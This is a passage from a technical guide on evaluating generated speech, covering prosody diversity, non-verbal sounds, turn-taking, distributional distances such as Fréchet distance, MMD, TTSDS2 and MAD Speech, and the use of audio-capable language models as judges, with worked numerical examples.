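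Naturalness ratings are a poor test of a prosody measure because they depend on much besides pitch. A related score that predicts tokens for the words reached 0.72 on SOMOS, so intelligibility may have influenced those listeners more than intonation did. TTScore-pro also does not measure rhythm, loudness or phrasing, and like other likelihood scores it probably scores ordinary intonation higher than a surprising but apt reading.

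### Measuring the variety of readings

A model that reads every sentence the same way may have acceptable prosody each time and still sound monotonous. *Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes DS-WED, which measures how much two readings of the same text differ. A text-to-speech system generates the same sentence in the same voice with different random seeds. The program trims the silence at both ends of each recording, converts the recording to a sequence of HuBERT tokens of 50 types, and finds the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other.

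Suppose one reading gives the tokens 7 7 7 12 12 30. A reading that holds the first and last sounds longer gives 7 7 7 7 12 12 30 30, which is a distance of 2 from the first reading. A reading that reaches the second sound earlier gives 7 7 12 12 12 30, which is a distance of 1 from the first. Tokens that mostly track speech sounds can therefore still reveal differences in timing.

Twenty graduate students rated how different the two readings in each pair sounded. DS-WED's correlation with their ratings averaged 0.77, compared with 0.66 for mel-cepstral distortion and 0.30 for the error in log pitch. Yang and colleagues computed each correlation within a group of five readings of one sentence by one system, so the results show that DS-WED can pick out the most different pair in a group, but not that it ranks systems as listeners would. The raters could also see the waveforms, which may have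 drawn their attention to timing.

DS-WED rises with any difference between readings, good or bad. Changing the speed of F5-TTS's recordings by up to 20% raised its average DS-WED by 26.7%, although uniform speeding up or slowing down adds no new intonation. Mispronounced words also raise the distance. *Rhythm-TTS* (2025) therefore divides it by the word error rate, but when errors are rare, a small change in that rate can change the score a lot. A distance of 112 gives about 2,800 at an error rate of 4% and twice that at 2%, even if the readings are equally varied. Reporting the distance and the word error rate separately is safer.

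DS-WED can be useful after preference training, which may make a model's speech clearer but more uniform. Training CosyVoice 2 for intelligibility in this way lowered its DS-WED by 18.8% on LibriSpeech. In open-ended continuations, different random seeds produce different words, so DS-WED would mostly reflect differences in wording. It therefore suits models that can also read a fixed text. Yang and colleagues have tested it only on English. Comparing the pitch distributions of whole collections of speech does not require matching words.

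### Laughter, breaths, sighs and fillers

Evaluating a non-verbal sound involves checking that it is present, comes in the right place and sounds natural. *NVV-SuperBench* (Xue, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tests all three in English and Chinese. It covers 45 types of sound, from sighs and giggles to gulps, with 50 sentences per type in each language. Some systems receive a description of the desired speech, and others receive text with a tag such as "laugh" at the point where the sound belongs.

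The researchers first tried using Gemini 2.5 Pro to list the non-verbal sounds in a recording. They judged this unreliable because it reported sounds that were not there and confused similar ones. For systems that use tags, they instead give it the recording, the transcript and the expected sound. Gemini labels the sound as present or absent and, if present, marks its position in the transcript. A sound counts as correct if its position is within a fixed number of words (or characters, in Chinese) of the tag. A laugh in the wrong place counts as both an unwanted sound and a missing one.

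Ninety-seven people took part in the listening tests. For accuracy, they gave a 0 if the sound was absent or almost inaudible, and otherwise rated its type and rough position from 1 to 5. They separately rated how natural and effective it sounded. The table shows Gemini's F1 and the listeners' accuracy ratings for four of the eight tag-based systems.

| System | Types of sound supported | English, F1 / listeners | Chinese, F1 / listeners |
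|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 12 | 0.72 / 4.21 | 0.68 / 3.41 |
| ChatTTS | 1 | 0.66 / 3.40 | 0.70 / 2.23 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 8 | 0.46 / 2.22 | 0.50 / 1.65 |
| Fish-Speech | 7 | 0.43 / 1.04 | 0.60 / 0.13 |

The Chinese result for Fish-Speech suggests a serious detection problem. Gemini labelled the requested sound as present and in the right place in about 60% of recordings, but listeners' average rating was close to 0, meaning they hardly ever heard it. Gemini may have labelled inaudible sounds as present because it was told what to expect. Across the tag-based systems, the rank correlation between F1 and listeners' ratings, calculated from the published figures, is 0.88 for the eight tested in English but only 0.64 for the seven tested in Chinese.

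ChatTTS has the best Chinese F1 partly because each system is tested only on the sounds it supports, and ChatTTS supports only laughter. The number of supported sounds should appear next to any accuracy score.

General quality scores cannot replace direct measures of non-verbal sounds. CosyVoice 2 had the highest English DNSMOS of the tag-based systems, but its accuracy rating was just over half of ElevenLabs'. Word error rate can penalise speech for containing a non-verbal sound. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a word error rate of 58.8% in English, although listeners rated its naturalness 4.00. Xue and colleagues attribute the high error rate to repeated or extra speech and to long laughs that the recogniser transcribed as "ha ha ha".

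A speech language model that continues a prompt has no tag to follow, so the evaluator must again rely on open-ended detection. Detection errors then distort comparisons between models. Suppose 20 of 100 real clips contain a laugh, and 5 of 100 generated ones do. A detector that finds 80% of laughs and wrongly reports one in 10% of the other clips will count 24 in the real speech (16 correct and 8 false) and about 14 in the generated speech (4 correct and 9 or 10 false). The true difference is fourfold, but the measured difference is less than twofold. Labelling a few hundred clips by hand gives estimates of both error rates, which the evaluator can use to correct the counts.

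Those estimates have to be made separately for each sound. Breaths make up most of the non-verbal sounds in *NonverbalTTS* (2025), an English speech corpus, and laughter is the next most common. A detector that handles breaths well could therefore look accurate overall and still miss most sighs.

Fillers such as "um" are closer to words, and a speech recogniser trained to transcribe them can identify when they occur. NVV-SuperBench is of little use for evaluating fillers because, for types of sound easily confused with interjections such as "uh" and "um", it excludes sentences containing those interjections.

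Measuring naturalness still largely depends on listeners. A general predictor scores the whole utterance, so a half-second mechanical laugh may hardly affect the result. *NVMOS* (2026) introduces a dataset of expert ratings for synthetic and natural non-verbal sounds, as a step towards predicting their quality automatically.

### SpeechParaling-Bench

*SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a wider test that combines non-verbal sounds with prosody, emotion and voice. It covers more than 100 vocal features with 1,001 spoken requests in Chinese and English. In one task, the model has to repeat a sentence in a given manner, such as in a whisper or with a sigh. In another, it has to change manner partway through, for example from happy to sad. In the third, the model hears someone speak in a certain tone, perhaps sarcastically or while laughing, and has to reply suitably without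 any instruction about delivery.

Gemini 3 Pro compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, in random order. The winner gets a point and a tie gives each half a point, so a candidate that scores 50% is level with the baseline. Against the Chinese baseline, Doubao's voice model, OpenAI's GPT Audio scored 35.6% on repeating sentences in a given manner but 63.3% on changing manner, a strength that an overall score would hide. Changing manner was the hardest task overall. The judge gave responses an average of 56.5 out of 100 on it, against 66.0 for a constant manner and 68.6 for replies.

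Liu and colleagues also had people judge 416 pairs of responses. The rankings from people and from Gemini had a correlation of 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English, but each ranking contains only five models, so 0.90 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. The correlations don't measure how often Gemini agreed with people on individual pairs, which matters more when comparing two checkpoints.

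The researchers also examined 67 unsuitable Chinese replies from Gemini Audio. In 29 of them (43.3%), the model had overlooked something in the user's voice, such as the sarcasm in "perfect", which it took as praise. Measures of the output alone will miss this fault, because a reply can sound pleasant even when the model has misread the user's tone.

### Turn-taking in dialogue

Conversation also involves deciding when to speak, and researchers describe this timing with four terms. An inter-pausal unit is a stretch of one person's speech with no silence longer than a set limit, often 0.2 seconds. A pause is a silence between two units by the same speaker, and a gap is a silence between units by different speakers. An overlap is a period when both people speak at once.

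In this invented ten-second conversation, speaker A describes a visit to a flat where the ceiling had fallen in, and speaker B responds.

| Seconds | A | B | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–1.8 | speaks | | |
| 1.8–2.4 | | | pause, 0.6 s |
| 2.4–3.8 | speaks | | |
| 3.8–4.2 | speaks | "mm-hm" | overlap, 0.4 s |
| 4.2–5.9 | speaks | | |
| 5.9–6.2 | | | gap, 0.3 s |
| 6.2–8.6 | | speaks | |
| 8.6–8.9 | speaks | speaks | overlap, 0.3 s |
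| 8.9–10.0 | speaks | | |

There are five inter-pausal units, three by A and two by B, lasting 9.8 seconds in total. Subtracting the 0.7 seconds of overlap and adding the 0.9 seconds of silence gives the full ten seconds, which is a useful check on the software. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.7 seconds would merge A's first two units and remove the pause. Real and generated dialogues therefore need the same limit and the same voice activity detector.

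dGSLM, a successor to GSLM from 2022, generates both sides of a telephone conversation on separate channels. Its developers extracted these events from its dialogues and from real calls, then compared how many there were per minute and how long they lasted. This can reveal a model that leaves long silences or never overlaps. It is better to compare the whole spread of durations than the averages, because a model that alternates between instant replies and two-second silences could have the same average gap as people.

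Events can happen at the wrong moments even when their distributions are identical. Suppose B laughs for 0.4 seconds when A mentions the ceiling, instead of saying "mm-hm". The laugh would be rude, but the number and length of every event could stay the same. If a model generates both speakers, it could also move A's 0.6-second pause from the end of a clause to between "the" and "ceiling" without changing the totals. Prosody measures have the same weakness, since a model can stress the usual number of words but the wrong ones.

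Tests of full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time, judge a model's timing against what the user is doing. According to de Seyssel and Dhekane, Full-Duplex-Bench evaluates how a model handles a user's pauses, gives short signals of listening such as "mm-hm", takes its turn smoothly and responds to interruptions. If B were the model in the example, it would perform well by staying silent during A's pause at 1.8 seconds, starting 0.3 seconds after A finishes, and stopping 0.3 seconds after A cuts in. A model that started speaking at 1.8 seconds would fail at handling pauses, even if its average gap were normal.

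Such tests do not show whether a response suits what the other person said. An evaluator can check whether a measure is sensitive to this by moving the laughs and "mm-hms" in real conversations to random points in the other person's speech, keeping their number and length. If the score hardly changes, the measure does not distinguish well-timed responses from badly timed ones.

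## Comparing collections of real and generated speech

A distributional measure compares a collection of generated speech with a collection of real speech. A single continuation has no correct pitch, speaking rate or number of pauses, but a thousand real recordings show how often people speak high or low, quickly or slowly, which gives an approximate standard for a thousand generated continuations. The recordings don't have to be matched, and the words in the two collections can be completely different.

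Generated speech should match the real collection's range of values rather than reach the best possible value. *TTSDS* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2024) gives the example of children's speech, on which recognisers make many errors. A model that imitates children well should therefore also get a high word error rate.

A lack of variety in synthetic speech matters when the speech is used as training data, but people who rate one recording at a time can miss it. In *Evaluating and reducing the distance between synthetic and real speech distributions* (2022), the same researchers tested two speech recognisers on real recordings. The one trained on synthetic speech had a word error rate of 48.6%, compared with 13.3% for the one trained on real speech. Varying the synthetic speech more in pitch, loudness, speed, noise and echo lowered the 48.6% to 44.0%, so lack of variety explains at least some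 of the gap.

### The distance for one feature

Suppose an evaluator measures the average pitch of each recording in two collections of equal size. To compare them, a program sorts each collection from lowest to highest and pairs the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the root mean square of the differences within pairs:

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2},$$

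where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the sorted values. If three real recordings have pitches of 140, 180 and 220 hertz and three generated ones have 175, 190 and 205, the differences are 35, 10 and −15. Their squares average about 517, so the distance is 22.7 hertz.

If both collections follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the program can skip the sorting. A real recording that is $z$ standard deviations above average has a pitch of $\mu_r + z\sigma_r$, and its partner has $\mu_g + z\sigma_g$. Squaring the difference and averaging over all recordings gives

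$$d^2 = (\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2,$$

because $z$ averages 0 and $z^2$ averages 1. Researchers usually call this version the Fréchet distance.

Suppose real speech has a mean pitch of 180 hertz with a standard deviation of 40, and generated speech has a mean of 190 with a standard deviation of 15. The distance is √(10² + 25²), or about 26.9 hertz. Matching the means would lower it only to 25, while matching the standard deviations would lower it to 10. Comparing only the means would miss the larger problem, which is that the generated speech varies too little in pitch.

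The shortcut works only if the curves are bell-shaped. A model that produces half its recordings at 140 hertz and half at 220 would have a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 40, the same as the real speech. The Fréchet formula would therefore give a distance of zero, although none of the model's recordings are near 180. Sorting and pairing would give about 25 hertz. A similar mismatch occurred in the 2022 study, where the baseline system's pitch values had two peaks and the real ones had one.

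### The distance for an embedding

An embedding has hundreds of numbers, and the Fréchet distance extends to all of them together:

$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average embeddings of the two collections. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ contain how much each number in the embedding varies and how each pair of numbers varies together, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the numbers vary independently, the formula is the one-feature formula summed over all of them. Some programs report $d$ and others $d^2$, which for the pitch example would be 26.9 or 725.

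Estimating the covariances takes a lot of speech. For an embedding of 768 numbers, each matrix has nearly 300,000 distinct entries, and errors in these estimates increase the distance even when both collections are real. In *High Fidelity Speech Synthesis with Adversarial Networks*, Bińkowski, Donahue and colleagues (2019) used embeddings from a speech recogniser and collections of 10,000 two-second clips. Real speech scored 0.161 against other real speech, and their best text-to-speech model scored 0.184, so most of the model's score was estimation error. The results table should include a row comparing real speech with other real speech, using the same number of recordings as for the models.

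Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this bias and does not assume bell curves. It starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two embeddings. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(a,b)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly that happens. With $m$ real embeddings $r_i$ and $n$ generated embeddings $g_i$, the standard estimate is

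$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(r_i,r_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(g_i,g_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(r_i,g_j).$$

The measure adds the average similarity among real recordings to the average similarity among generated ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. If these averages are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.45, the result is 0.30 + 0.80 − 0.90 = 0.20. The value of 0.80 means that the generated recordings are very similar to one another. If the model matched real speech perfectly, all three averages would be about 0.30 and the result would be about zero.

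Kim and colleagues' January 2026 paper on the Fréchet Speech Distance misprints the formulas for both distances, so it is not a reliable source for implementing them. The Fréchet formula has commas in place of a minus and a plus sign. The MMD formula adds the similarity between the groups instead of subtracting it, an error that also appears in the 2019 paper. Checking that two random halves of one real collection have an MMD close to zero catches this kind of error.

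*Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (2025) describes the evidence on which distance is better as inconclusive and notes that either one is only as good as its embedding.

Research on text suggests that MMD can avoid a flaw in perplexity. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) compares 80 continuations from each model with a pool of 256 written by humans. Perplexity ranked greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, above every other source, including people. The MMD-based measure placed human text closest to the pool and, among the ordinary left-to-right methods, greedy decoding furthest from it.

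### Choosing the embedding

Kim and colleagues tested five embedding networks on speech. Three are self-supervised (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM), one is the encoder of the Whisper speech recogniser, and one is ECAPA-TDNN, which recognises speakers. They averaged each network's output over time to get one vector per recording. Their collection of real speech was 100 hours of LibriSpeech, about 28,000 recordings.

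They first added noise to other real recordings, in steps from barely audible to as loud as the speech. A useful distance should grow at each step, and it generally did with the self-supervised networks. With Whisper, the Fréchet distance behaved erratically at some moderate levels of artificial noise, possibly because a recogniser learns to ignore noise. With ECAPA-TDNN, neither distance rose as expected when the noise was recorded in real places.

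They then measured how much speech the distances need. With WavLM embeddings and randomly chosen recordings, both settled near their final values within about three hours of speech, or roughly 1,500 seven-second continuations. Both rose sharply when the sample contained very few speakers, especially the Fréchet distance. The test used real speech and checked only whether the distances stabilized, so it does not show that three hours is enough to distinguish two similar checkpoints. Repeating the calculation on several random subsets would show how much the distances vary by chance.

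None of the embeddings passed statistical tests for a normal distribution. The Fréchet distance still mostly followed MMD as noise increased, except with Whisper, so non-normality mattered little in this experiment. It could matter more when a model produces a few distinct types of voice, as in the two-pitch example.

The researchers concluded that WavLM was the most stable choice, partly because it gave real speech the lowest distances. That reason is weak by itself because each network has its own scale. Real speech from the easier test set had a Fréchet distance of 0.16 with WavLM and 20,407 with ECAPA-TDNN. Ratios are more informative, and they show that WavLM also separated real from synthetic speech most clearly. The distance for XTTS, the synthetic system closest to real speech by WavLM's measure, was 6.6 times the distance for real speech with WavLM, 4.4 times with HuBERT and only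 1.4 times with Whisper.

The distance also depends on which real recordings are used as the reference. Real speech from LibriSpeech's harder test set had a WavLM distance of 0.60, nearly four times that of the easier set, because the reference collection contained only clean recordings. XTTS was closer to the reference than this real speech was by MMD with HuBERT (2.73 against 3.77), though it had the advantage of imitating speakers from the reference collection. For continuations, a sensible reference is real speech recorded under the same conditions as the prompts, with a second real set from the same source as a control.

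### Why a good voice can have a bad distance

Kim and colleagues also had 32 people rate the naturalness of real speech and speech from four text-to-speech systems. The table shows the ratings alongside the Fréchet distances computed with WavLM.

| Source | Voices | Listeners' rating | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | Many | 4.52 | 0.16 |
| VITS | One | 4.25 | 2.44 |
| XTTS | Many | 4.16 | 1.06 |
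| YourTTS | Many | 3.75 | 1.90 |
| Tacotron 2 | One | 3.63 | 2.58 |

Across all five sources, the rank correlation between closeness to real speech and listeners' ratings is 0.7. Real speech ranks first on both, which is an easy result to get. Without real speech, the correlation falls to 0.4, and four systems are far too few to distinguish that from chance.

VITS causes the disagreement. Listeners liked it best of the synthetic systems, but it has a single voice and the reference collection has 251 speakers. The missing voices increase the distance, but people rating one clip at a time could not notice them. Whether having a single voice is a fault depends on the product. A model that continues anyone's speech needs many voices, but a navigation system needs only one, so its reference collection should contain only that voice.

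The paper also lists MMD values next to the ratings and labels them as WavLM values, but they match the HuBERT values in its fuller results. The Fréchet values are consistent in both places, so they are safer to rely on.

The distances agree better with another test in the same paper. The researchers fine-tuned a recogniser on each system's speech and tested it on real recordings. On the easier test set, the error rates ranked all five sources in the same order as the WavLM Fréchet distance. This fits the 2022 result, since a recogniser benefits from varied training speech whether or not listeners notice the variety.

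Agreement with listeners can be much higher when all the systems are meant to have the same voice. Bińkowski and colleagues compared eight versions of one text-to-speech model, all trained on one actor's speech. Their published figures give a rank correlation of 0.93 between closeness to real speech and listeners' ratings. But the ratings ranged from 1.9 to 4.2, and a high correlation is easier to get when quality varies this much. Among the three best versions, rated between 4.15 and 4.21, the distances (0.184, 0.193 and 0.184) did not follow the ratings. Neighbouring checkpoints are likely to be about this close in quality, so the distance may not rank them correctly.

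### Distances for continuations

Chou and colleagues (2026) applied the Fréchet distance to a speech language model's continuations. They compared a speech-only model with a version that also generates text, slightly ahead of the speech. The version with text was closer to real speech when measured with embeddings from emotion2vec, a network for recognising emotion, but other measures of the sound got worse. For the models trained and tested on audiobooks, speaker similarity fell from 0.49 to 0.36 and UTMOS from 3.23 to 2.86.

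The lower emotion2vec distance may be due to better wording. Transcript perplexity fell from 160 to 63, and the researchers warn that emotion2vec embeddings may contain information about words as well as emotion. They therefore do not treat the lower distance as proof that the voice expresses emotion better. They also embedded each prompt together with its continuation, so part of every generated recording was real speech. A lower distance is hard to interpret without knowing what information the embedding contains.

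Comparing the frequencies of phone sequences, which can expose babble, also avoids relying on an embedding. Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, introduced this comparison for a model that provides no convenient token probabilities. If $p_r$ and $p_g$ are the frequencies of the sequences in real and generated speech and $m$ is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

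$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac12\sum_s p_r(s)\ln\frac{p_r(s)}{m(s)}+\frac12\sum_s p_g(s)\ln\frac{p_g(s)}{m(s)}.$$

Suppose there are only two possible sequences. Real speech uses them equally often, while generated speech uses one 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average frequencies are 70% and 30%, and the divergence is about 0.10. It would be 0 for identical frequencies and 0.69 for collections with no sequence in common.

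This divergence kept falling as the researchers used more computing power, while the opinion-score predictors they tested soon levelled off near their values for real speech. The divergence can therefore track progress after predicted quality has stopped changing. But it covers only short stretches of speech. A model with 16 billion parameters had a lower divergence than the researchers' earlier models, yet its longer passages still lacked coherence.

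Chou and colleagues' results give a clearer reason for caution. Adding text cut the audiobook model's perplexity by more than half but lowered its divergence for five-phone sequences only from 0.50 to 0.49. Five phones make up about one or two words, so a model can match how often these sequences occur in real speech and still produce sentences that make no sense.

### TTSDS2

A single embedding mixes many properties of speech, so a large distance between real and generated speech does not show which ones differ. TTSDS2 (Minixhofer et al.) scores four factors separately, using several features for each, and averages the four scores.

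| Factor | Features |
|---|---|
| Generic | Embeddings from WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 |
| Speaker | Embeddings from two speaker-recognition networks |
| Prosody | Pitch, two estimates of speaking rate, and embeddings from a prosody network |
| Intelligibility | Final-layer outputs of two speech recognisers |

For single numbers such as pitch, the program uses the sorted comparison. For embeddings, it uses the Fréchet formula.

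The raw distances can't be averaged, because pitch is in hertz and an embedding has no unit. TTSDS2 solves this by also measuring how far the generated speech is from four collections of artificial noise: two kinds of random values, all ones and all zeros. It keeps the distance to the nearest of these. The score for each feature is

$$S = 100\times\frac{W_{\text{noise}}}{W_{\text{real}}+W_{\text{noise}}}.$$

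The score has no units because they cancel. It is 100 when the feature's distribution is identical to that of real speech, 0 when it matches that of noise, and 50 when it is equally far from both.

In the pitch example, the distance to real speech was 26.9 hertz. If the distance to the nearest noise is 120 hertz, the score is 100 × 120 / (26.9 + 120), or about 82. If the mean had shifted by 10 hertz with no loss of variety, the score would be about 92.

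The score also depends on the noise distance. If that distance were 200 hertz instead of 120, the same generated speech would score 88 without being any closer to real speech. The raw distances for each feature are therefore worth keeping, especially when a small difference in score would decide between two checkpoints.

In practice, systems score only near the top of the scale. In the developers' test, the 20 text-to-speech systems averaged between 81.7 and 91.8, and real speech averaged 93.2. A score of 85 was among the lowest. Averaging can also hide a serious fault in one factor. Factor scores of 95, 95, 95 and 75, for example, give a respectable overall score of 90.

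The developers chose the features without using listeners' ratings. They split each real dataset in half, scored one half against the other, and dropped any feature whose scores averaged below 95 or varied a lot between datasets. This ruled out word error rate, which gave real speech low scores, although the 2024 version of the measure had used it. They also dropped a fifth factor for noise and other artefacts.

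They tried replacing the plain average with weights fitted to listeners' ratings, but the best weights changed from one kind of speech to another, and some were negative. On three of four kinds of speech left out of the fitting, the plain average agreed better with listeners. On the fourth, children's speech, the fitted weights did much better.

TTSDS2 needs only 50 to 100 recordings, according to its developers, because errors in the separate features partly cancel out. Computing one score took about nine minutes on an ordinary processor. TTSDS2 scores agreed with listeners' ratings more consistently than 16 other measures, but the individual factors are less reliable. Across the four kinds of speech, the correlation with naturalness ratings ranged from 0.59 to 0.86 for the speaker factor but only from 0.34 to 0.60 for prosody. If the prosody score drops, it is worth listening to some recordings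 to check whether the intonation got worse.

The formula does not require the two collections to contain the same words, so it can score continuations. However, the developers tested it on text-to-speech systems that imitated speakers from the reference collection. Continuations that lose the prompt's voice should lower the speaker factor only if the new voices are unusual for the reference collection as a whole.

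### MAD Speech

A Fréchet distance rises when variety is lost, but also when the recordings are noisy or the average voice is wrong. MAD Speech measures variety separately. Futeral, Agostinelli and colleagues (2024) designed it to cover five facets: voice, gender, emotion, accent and background noise.

The first component, SpeechSim, is a network trained to give nearby embeddings to different chunks of the same recording. These embeddings mix all five facets, with voice dominating, so the researchers used labelled recordings to train a small extra network for each facet. The accent network, for example, learned to bring speakers with the same accent together and push speakers with different accents apart.

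The second component turns a set of embeddings into one number. For gender, the researchers recommend the average cosine dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. For the other facets, they use the Vendi score. A program puts the cosine similarities of all $n$ recordings into a table, divides every entry by $n$, and computes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, which add up to 1. The score is

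$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right).$$

The score behaves like a count of distinct types. Ten identical recordings score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. If five recordings share one voice and the other five share a completely different one, the score is 2. If eight share one voice and the other two each have their own, the score is 1.9 rather than 3, because rare voices count for less.

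To validate the measures, the researchers built sets of real recordings of known variety. For voice, each set had 200 recordings of one gender, from 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 33 speakers. For gender, they varied the proportion of women. For accent and emotion, they varied how evenly the recordings were spread over the labelled classes. For background noise, they varied the number of noise types. They built 100 random sets at each level and checked whether the score put the levels in the right order.

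| Facet | Average rank correlation with true variety |
|---|---|
| Voice | 0.99 (men), 1.00 (women) |
| Gender | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| Emotion | 0.99 |
| Accent | 1.00 |
| Background noise | 0.47 |

The background result is poor for any one set of recordings, but the order was perfect when the researchers first averaged the scores of the 100 sets at each level. The measure is noisy but works on average, so an evaluator should compute it on many sets of continuations.

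The emotion result is less reliable than it appears because the test recordings came from the same two collections of acted speech, and the same actors, as the training recordings. Training the network on one collection and testing it on the other lowered the correlation to 0.71 or 0.32, depending on which collection was used for training. The correlation for emotional speech from a new model is likely to be closer to these figures.

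Another test changed two facets in opposite directions by adding speakers while making the genders less balanced. The gender measure tracked the gender balance, and the voice measure tracked the number of speakers. A score from the general SpeechSim embeddings also tracked the number of speakers but did not reflect the change in gender balance, which supports using a separate network for each facet. None of these tests involved listeners, so they show that the scores track labels but not whether people would hear the same differences in variety.

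MAD Speech can detect the loss of variety that comes from keeping only the best-sounding output. Futeral and colleagues generated many versions of the same speech with an AudioLM model, divided them into groups, and kept the version with the highest predicted quality from each group. Picking from four versions instead of two never gave a more varied set in voice, emotion, accent or background. Lowering the temperature also reduced the variety of voices. Both changes may raise the average predicted opinion score, so it makes sense to report variety alongside it.

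The numbers are not literal counts, however. FastSpeech 2, trained on a single reader, had a voice score of 19.3 on sets of 128 recordings, while Bark, which picks random voices, had 39.4. A table of results therefore needs a row for a single real speaker as well as one for the full real collection. Higher is not always better either. A model that switched to a random voice after each prompt could have more variety than real continuations of the same prompts. (Measures of repetition in transcripts cover variety in the words.)

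### What comparisons of collections miss

A few terrible recordings hardly change the statistics of a large collection, even though users would remember them. If 2 of 200 continuations end in a shriek, the average of each embedding number moves by only 1% of the difference between a shriek and ordinary speech. An evaluator should therefore also score each recording and listen to the lowest-scoring ones.

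A distance between collections can also miss wrong words. Minixhofer and colleagues acknowledge that TTSDS2 does not identify systems that fail to read the given text, so their public benchmark separately reports how many recordings have high word error rates. For continuations, the equivalent check is to measure from a transcript whether the words make sense. Copying is harder to catch, because a model that replayed varied recordings from its training data could get a nearly perfect distance.

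For speech language models, the most important thing these scores don't measure is whether each continuation fits its prompt. If someone shuffled a model's continuations so that each one followed the wrong prompt, a cheerful man's opening might lead into a sad woman's voice. Every distance and variety score computed on the continuations would still be the same, because the collection would not have changed.

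One way to include the context is to compare the changes from prompt to continuation instead of the continuations themselves. Suppose two real prompts have pitches of 140 and 220 hertz, and their real continuations have pitches of 142 and 218. The changes are +2 and −2. If a model produces the same two continuation pitches in the opposite order, the distance between the real and generated continuations is zero. But the model's changes are +78 and −78, which are a distance of 76 hertz from the real changes. The same calculation works for loudness, speaking rate or the difference between two embeddings.

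## Using audio-capable language models as judges

A program can measure how properties such as pitch change from a prompt to its continuation, but many kinds of fit between the two have no ready measurement. An audio judge is a language model that accepts recordings as well as text. An evaluator can give it a prompt and a continuation and ask in ordinary words whether their tones match, without first training a classifier or collecting ratings. However, the answer may depend on something other than the sound, such as the order of the recordings or a label in the instructions.

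### Running a comparison

The evaluator first writes a rubric, which tells the judge what to listen for and which answers it may give. Each query should cover one property, because a question about overall quality lets a clear recording make up for an unsuitable tone. A rubric for emotional fit could be as short as this:

> You will hear a prompt, then continuation A, then continuation B. Decide whose tone of voice better fits the feeling in the prompt. A good fit has the right kind of emotion at the right strength, so more emotion is not automatically better. The feeling may change if the words explain why. Ignore loudness, length, recording quality and how interesting the words are. Answer A, B or tie. Answer tie if most listeners would not notice a difference.

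The line about strength follows Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechCritic*, who told their human raters "do not simply reward more emotion".

The judge can rate recordings one at a time or compare them in pairs. Rating ten checkpoints takes ten queries per prompt, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90. But a judge that answers in whole numbers from 1 to 5 gives many recordings the same score, which can hide small differences between checkpoints. A reasonable compromise is to compare each checkpoint with one fixed older model, also in both orders, which takes 20 queries per prompt.

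Each pair should go to the judge in both orders. If it picks the same recording both times, that recording wins. If its choice changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie. The judge's answers also vary at random, so it helps to repeat each query a few times and take the most common answer. The win rate is then

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\text{wins}+0.5\times\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}.$$

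Suppose a new checkpoint wins on 38 of 100 prompts, the old one wins on 27, and 35 are ties. If ties count as half a win, the new checkpoint's win rate is (38 + 17.5) / 100, or 55.5%. Two equally good checkpoints would produce a split at least as uneven as 38 to 27 about one time in five, so this is weak evidence of progress. Repeating the queries makes each verdict steadier but doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 100 prompts.

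*DRAMA-Eval* (Hu, Yang et al., 2026) used a similar procedure on 1,038 scenes from films, podcasts and other sources. Gemini 3.8 Flash compared each generated scene with the real recording on six criteria. A generated scene won only if the judge chose it in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results of three full runs. The reported error margins are mostly below one point, but they reflect only differences between runs. With about 500 scenes in each language, the choice of scenes adds an uncertainty of up to about four points either way.

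The rubric also forces a tie on "interaction between speakers" when a scene has only one speaker, as about a third do. If those ties count as half a win, a model that lost every multi-speaker comparison would still score about 17% on that question. It is better to exclude scenes from questions that don't apply to them.

### Agreement with people

Hu and colleagues asked people to label some of the same pairs as a win for the generated audio, a win for the real recording, or a tie. The judge got full credit for matching a person's label, half credit if only one of them answered "tie", and none for picking the opposite winner. The consensus figures use the most common human label and leave out pairs where no two people agreed.

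| Criterion | Agreement with individuals | Agreement with consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Following the instructions | 65% | 66% |
| Prosody and fluency | 66% | 68% |
| Expressiveness | 66% | 72% |
| Interaction between speakers | 73% | 82% |
| Flow across the scene | 69% | 77% |
| Immersion in the scene | 69% | 76% |

Half credit inflates these figures. A judge that always answered "tie" would get at least 50%. If people labelled 30% of the pairs as ties, it would get 65%, about the same as Gemini's score on following instructions. Anyone who uses this scoring should also report the always-tie score. The highest figure in the table, 82%, comes from only 38 scenes.

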